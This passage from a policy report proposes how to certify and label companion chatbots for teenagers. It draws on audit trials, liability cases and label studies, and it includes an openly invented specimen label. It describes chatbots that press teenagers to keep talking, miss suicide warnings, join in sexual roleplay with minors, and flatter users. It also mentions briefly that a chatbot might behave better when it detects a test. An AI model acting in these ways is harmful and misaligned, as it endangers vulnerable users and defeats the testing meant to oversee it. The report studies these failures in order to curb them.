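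Legal minimums are harder to set for chatbots than for passwords. An inspector can check in minutes whether all cameras of one model share a password, but a minimum standard for how chatbots respond to users in crisis needs a defined test, a threshold and a decision about how much error to tolerate. A law that fixed those details could become outdated as quickly as a label. A legal duty to retest after major changes, keep the results and report serious failures would probably last longer.

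### What a certifier must be able to do

TRUSTe promised yearly reviews but skipped more than 1,000 of them, so a renewal rule is of little use unless someone outside the certifier can check whether the reviews happened. A public registry could show the date and result of each review.

A yearly review would be too slow for a chatbot. The company should have to tell the certifier about every change to the model, instructions, filters or features, including those it considers minor. The certifier could then run a short test after each change, and a full one if the results looked worse. The short test would still need enough conversations to detect a decline. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate in crisis conversations doubled from 5% to 10%, and the threshold for a full test was set so that an unchanged chatbot would rarely reach it. A test of 50 conversations would detect the increase less than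 40% of the time, while a test of 300 would detect it about 95% of the time.

The certifier also needs to test what customers get, by buying a toy in a shop or opening ordinary chatbot accounts without telling the company. A company that knew which accounts belonged to the certifier could give them a safer version. The certifier can keep a toy as evidence, but the version of a chatbot it tested may be replaced the same day, so it should save full transcripts with the date and time.

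No certifier can retest every product constantly, so it has to choose which ones to check. In a separate consultation on radio equipment, the FCC asked whether to concentrate on devices closest to the legal limits. That approach would suit safety labels, since products tend to cluster just above a threshold, where a small decline would take them below it. Some checks should still be random, or companies with scores well above the threshold would know that their products wouldn't be retested.

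Complaints can reveal faults that the tests miss. One complaint proves little about a chatbot that holds millions of conversations, but forty similar complaints in the week after an update are a good reason to test again. The certifier can see that pattern only if complaints go to it as well as to the company.

When a product no longer deserves its label, people need to find out. A manufacturer can't remove a mark from boxes already in people's homes. A registry helps only those who look at it, and few will if they behave like Chrome's users, who rarely opened the panel behind a company's name. With a chatbot, though, the certifier could require the company to notify every user inside the app. Deleting the seal would not be enough, because people often don't notice when one is missing.

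Losing the label may be a weak punishment. If a seal brings a company an extra $500,000 a year and the company has a 10% chance of being caught breaking the rules, a fine would have to exceed $5 million to make cheating unprofitable. A private certifier usually can't impose such a fine, so it needs the support of a regulator that can. Wiley's lawyers point out that the FCC gives companies with the Cyber Trust Mark no special protection from lawsuits. The risk of being sued gives manufacturers a reason to keep the mark accurate, but it may also discourage some careful ones from applying.

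Heavy penalties can also make companies slower to admit a fault. OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong. If it had automatically lost a valuable label for a year by doing so, it would have had a reason to correct the fault quietly instead. A certifier could suspend the label while the company fixes the problem, restore it after a new test, and fine only companies that hide what they know.

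## Design features that would make an AI label informative

The designer of an AI safety label must make at least eight decisions, from what the label describes to when it expires, and each can prevent a known kind of failure. In the table, "tested on AI" means researchers have tried the remedy with AI systems, "tested elsewhere" means they have tried it with other products, and "only argued" means it rests on reasoning alone.

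| Design choice | Failure to prevent | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is labelled | A model's grade can be wrong for an app built on it, or for teenagers | Name the product, the version and the users it was tested for | Tested elsewhere, for the group of users; only argued for the version |
| What is claimed | An audit of a company's procedures tells parents little about what its chatbot says | Report observed behaviour | Tested on AI, but for accuracy and not safety |
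| Who tests | A company that picks its own tester can pick a lenient one | Assign testers at random and recheck a sample of their work | Tested elsewhere, in a large field trial |
| Who pays | A tester that lives on its clients' fees has a reason to please them | Pay a fixed fee from a common fund | Tested elsewhere, in the same trial |
| What scale it uses | Good results can offset dangerous ones, and top grades fill up | Report serious behaviours separately, and rescale any grades | Rescaling tested elsewhere; separate results only argued |
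| How it shows uncertainty | Six test conversations can look as convincing as 6,000 | Give the number of tests and a plausible range | Tested elsewhere, for trust but not for choices |
| Where it appears | Many people see the label after they have installed the app | Show it in app stores and search results | Tested elsewhere, in a laboratory |
| When it expires | An update can make the label false overnight | Set an expiry date, and end the label early if the product changes | Only argued |

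Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on a finished chatbot safety label. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues came closest. Its accuracy scores helped people pick better AI systems, but those systems were simulated. The evidence for naming a group of users comes from research on air conditioners, where people made better choices when they saw running costs for their own state.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments in which adding a numerical range to a figure lowered people's trust in it only slightly, while vaguer verbal warnings lowered it more. This should reassure a certifier who fears that giving a range will put readers off, but it doesn't show that parents would choose a safer chatbot.

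The evidence on placement comes from *Timing Is Everything?* (Egelman et al., 2009), a laboratory shopping study. The point at which shoppers saw a website's privacy rating significantly affected how much extra they would pay for better privacy. Timing mattered less to people who looked at several sites before buying. Many teenagers probably install the chatbot their friends use without looking at others, so the timing of a label could matter a good deal for them.

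### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence on who should test and who should pay comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and until a later reform each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards looked strict, since the state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

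*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards had failed. In factories under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken the measurements.

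The researchers and the regulator tried a different system for two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
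4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

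About six months after the last audits, the factories with the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations.

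The researchers tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They estimated the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, the regulator introduced random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015.

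This is much stronger evidence than opinion surveys can provide. For instance, the AI practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves or use a third party. But a chatbot scheme would differ from Gujarat's in two important ways.

First, the Gujarat audits were compulsory. If an AI label is voluntary, a chatbot company that wants to choose its own tester can stay out of the scheme, and companies with more to hide have a stronger reason to stay out. Even in Gujarat, roughly 30% of the factories filed no report in a given year, although the regulator could legally close them for it. Some of these had shut down or said the rule didn't cover them.

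Second, chatbot test results vary more by chance. If two honest laboratories each held 600 crisis conversations with a chatbot that fails in 3% of them, their results could differ by two percentage points through chance alone. A certifier that tied laboratories' pay to how closely their results agreed would have to allow for this variation to avoid penalizing them for it.

### When the certifier is at fault

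Certifiers might also be more careful if people harmed by a carelessly awarded label could sue them. In 1966, a Californian woman bought a pair of shoes with the *Good Housekeeping* seal and slipped in them on her vinyl floor the same day. She sued the magazine's publisher, Hearst, alleging that it had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), the California Court of Appeal held that a company must take ordinary care when, for its own gain, it endorses a product to encourage the public to buy it.

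Hearst had argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. The court answered that Hearst had presented itself as an independent party with special knowledge, so even an opinion could make it liable. The seal's promise of a refund did not limit what an injured buyer could claim. But the court refused to treat Hearst like a manufacturer, which can be liable for a defect even if it took care, because the seal implied at most that Hearst had examined samples. The court let the case proceed without deciding whether Hearst had been careless.

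A parent misled by a wrongly awarded chatbot seal may not succeed by suing the seller instead. The National Law Review describes a case in which a testing company certified a product that didn't meet the standard. The court found that a seller makes no false statement by truthfully saying that its product is certified, even if the certifier made a mistake, and cited decisions from six states that agreed.

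In Europe's best-known case, the French company PIP filled breast implants with a silicone gel it had not declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says its legal role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants, and points out that French courts found it to be a victim of the fraud.

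French judges have disagreed about what else the certifier should have done. In 2021, an appeal court ordered it to compensate more than 13,000 women. The judges said it should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants PIP made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In May 2023, France's highest court overturned all or part of several appeal rulings and sent the dispute back to a lower court. In 2024, it held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by warning signs, that could have revealed the defect, as Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. PIP's fraud came to light in 2010, so the women had waited well over a decade for a clear answer.

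Liability might improve labels, but none of these rulings shows that certifiers became more careful afterwards, and a certifier that fears lawsuits may respond by promising less. A label that reports specific results would at least make disputes easier to settle. If a certifier publishes that a chatbot failed 18 of 600 crisis tests, it has warned buyers that failures happen, so it would probably not be liable for one more. It could be liable if it had actually run only 60 tests.

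### What belongs on the front

A label with counts, ranges, dates and test conditions may be too long for a parent to read in an app store. Designers of device labels have dealt with this by putting a short label on the box and a longer one behind a link or QR code.

In *Ask the Experts*, Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) worked out what should go on each layer of a label for internet-connected devices. They interviewed 22 privacy and security experts and then surveyed them twice, showing them one another's arguments the second time. The interviews produced 47 candidate facts. Most experts wanted 12 of these on the front, including the kinds of data and sensors involved and the date when security updates would end. They wanted another 13 on the second layer, such as how long the company keeps the data. The researchers then showed a prototype label for a security camera to 15 people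 who had bought smart devices.

All 15 buyers understood the front of the label, though they didn't think it was a risk that footage could identify people, perhaps because security cameras are meant to do that. The researchers moved information about which companies receive or buy a user's data to the front, because eight buyers named it among the facts most likely to affect their choice. Some experts had wanted it on the second layer, since these companies change often. Two buyers worried that companies would use the second layer to hide bad news.

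Experts had also put the date of the latest software update on the second layer, but the researchers put it on the front with the version number because buyers need to know which version the label describes. This reason applies even more to a chatbot.

The experts also wanted independent privacy and security ratings on the front of the label, but Emami-Naeini and colleagues left them out because no organisation was rating a wide range of devices at the time. Such ratings are more feasible for chatbots now because outside groups already test many of them. The study was small, and each expert saw only a third of the facts in each survey, so four votes out of seven counted as a majority. The study supports the two-layer format but doesn't prove that shoppers would use it.

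### A specimen label

Pebble is an invented companion chatbot for teenagers. The front of its label could look like this:

| **Pebble 4.2, teen mode** (tested for ages 13 to 17) | Failures in 600 test conversations | Likely failure rate in such tests |
|---|---|---|
| Offered no crisis help when a teenager clearly mentioned suicide | 18 | 2% to 5% |
| Pressed a teenager to stay after they said goodbye | 234 | 35% to 43% |
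| Joined in sexual roleplay with a user who said they were under 18 | 0 | 0% to 0.5% |
| **Expires 28 February 2027, or when Pebble changes** | | |

The second layer, behind a link, would give the details:

| | |
|---|---|
| Tester | A laboratory that the scheme chose at random and paid from a common fund; a second laboratory repeated a fifth of the tests |
| Dates and version | 9 to 20 November 2026; app version 4.2, with the model, instructions and filters in use on those dates |
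| Test conditions | Ordinary accounts that the laboratory opened without telling the company; teen protections on; typed English; up to 20 messages per conversation; some questions kept secret |
| Marking | People read every crisis and roleplay transcript; an AI judge marked the goodbye tests, and people checked a sample |
| Not tested | Voice and images; memory over several weeks; other languages; teenagers who claim to be adults; indirect hints of suicide; data storage; effects on loneliness |

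The figures are made up, but the second behaviour is realistic to test. The MIT Media Lab reports that in ImpactBench's emotional conversations, models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of the tests for that behaviour.

The first two ranges come from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for estimating a rate from a sample. If p is the share of n conversations that failed, the limits of the 95% interval are:

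(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With 18 failures in 600 conversations, the observed failure rate (p) is 3%, and the limits are 1.9% and 4.7%. The third range uses the rule of three because there were no failures.

A parent can learn from this label in half a minute that Pebble refuses sexual roleplay, makes it hard to leave, and usually but not always offers help in an obvious crisis. A family with a lonely 13-year-old might reject it just because it is hard to leave.

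### The same results as a seal and as a grade

Suppose a seal requires a chatbot to fail no more than 5% of the crisis tests and 1% of the roleplay tests. Suppose also that a graded label gives an A for passing at least 90% of all the tests and a B for passing at least 80%. The table compares Pebble with two other invented chatbots, Otter and Lark.

| | Pebble | Otter | Lark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis failures (of 600) | 18 | 84 | 1 |
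| Goodbye failures (of 600) | 234 | 84 | 10 |
| Roleplay failures (of 600) | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Share of all tests passed | 86% | 86% | 99% |
| Grade | B | B | A |
| Seal | Yes | No | Yes |

A parent can't tell Pebble from Otter by the grades alone, even though Otter joins in sexual roleplay with a child in one test out of seven. The seals alone would let the parent avoid Otter but not distinguish Pebble from Lark, which missed far fewer crises than Pebble and rarely pressed anyone to stay. Neither format shows the version, the expiry date or what the laboratory left out, unless the certifier adds them.

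The seal would still be the better choice if there were room for only one symbol, because with a seal a good result can't offset a dangerous one. An app store could show the seal in its search results and the three lines on the app's own page.

### Will anyone read it?

Many parents won't read the label. Many fridge buyers in Houde's study used neither the seal nor the running costs, and a chatbot label takes more effort to use. Reading the label may not be enough either, since explicit warnings about a flattering chatbot lowered people's trust in it without clearly reducing its influence on them.

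A label can help people who never read it. One buyer in the study by Emami-Naeini and colleagues said that journalists and consumer groups would read the technical details and raise problems with regulators. An expert thought companies would leave fewer network connections open if they had to list them, even if customers didn't understand the list. The researchers also proposed a version that software can read. With such a label, an app store could hide chatbots with expired labels from children's accounts, and a school could compare 30 chatbots without opening 30 pages. These arguments are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

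### Do the numbers promise too much?

The range beside a figure such as "18 in 600" accounts only for chance variation in which conversations were sampled. It doesn't account for marking errors, unrealistic test conversations or a chatbot that behaves better when it detects a test. Any of these could put Pebble's real failure rate outside the 2% to 5% on its label.

A letter grade such as a B is subject to all of these errors too, and it doesn't show parents how large the test was. Parents may still misread the 3% as their own child's risk, so a certifier should check before launch that they understand it. If most of them don't, "failed about 1 test in 30" might work better.

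### Who can afford to be tested?

A thorough test costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If the test cost $50,000, a company with 10 million users would pay half a cent per user, while one with 10,000 users would pay $5 per user. A scheme that charged every company the same fee could drive small companies out of the market, or leave them without a label for reasons unrelated to safety.

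A common fund can solve much of this by separating what a company pays from what its test costs. Suppose the scheme tests 20 chatbots at $50,000 each and splits the $1 million bill in proportion to each company's users. A company with 40% of the users would pay $400,000, and one with 0.1% would pay $1,000. Large companies would object and could leave a voluntary scheme, so the fund probably needs a law or strong pressure from app stores.

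Small companies could also start with a shorter test. Three failures in 100 conversations is the same 3% rate as Pebble's, but the range widens to between 1% and 8%. Buyers could see from the wider range that less is known about the product. But a short test is a poor substitute where a failure could lead to a death, and a small companion app can be as dangerous to each of its users as a large one.

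### What a minimum rule does better

The strongest objection to labels is that people shouldn't have to shop for basic safety. One expert in the device-label study compared the problem to buying a space heater. Shoppers don't check the odds that a heater will burn the house down, because they expect the law to keep dangerous heaters out of shops.

This is right for severe harms. Imagine three chatbots that each have 1,000 crisis conversations with teenagers a year and fail in 2%, 6% and 25% of them. One in five users of the two worse chatbots switch to the best one because of a label, and a minimum rule makes the company with the worst chatbot cut its failure rate to 10%.

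| | Best chatbot | Middle chatbot | Worst chatbot | Total failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 60 | 250 | 330 |
| Label only | 28 | 48 | 200 | 276 |
| Minimum rule only | 20 | 60 | 100 | 180 |
| Both | 28 | 48 | 80 | 156 |

The rule prevents more failures than the label (150 versus 54) because it protects everyone who stays with the worst chatbot. Adding the label to the rule prevents another 24. The label would prevent more failures if companies improved their products to get better results, as Chile's cereal makers did, and fewer if not as many people switched chatbots.

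A minimum rule works only where a government can name a behaviour, measure it and defend a limit. Sexual roleplay with a child easily meets that test, as does failing to offer help after a user clearly mentions suicide. A limit on pressing users to stay is harder to define, because many messages fall between a friendly "talk to you tomorrow" and a manipulative claim that the chatbot will be heartbroken. A label lets parents decide for themselves what is acceptable without waiting for a legislature.

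The law can also make the label more reliable. If it requires every companion chatbot for teenagers to be tested, by a tester the company can't choose, unsafe companies can no longer opt out and a missing label becomes a clear warning. Regulators could also see from the results what the best companies already achieve, which would help them set the minimum standard. Once a rule against sexual roleplay with children was in force and compliance was regularly checked, Pebble's label would no longer need a line about it. The label could use that space for something parents still have to judge for themselves, such as whether the chatbot encourages a teenager to see friends.
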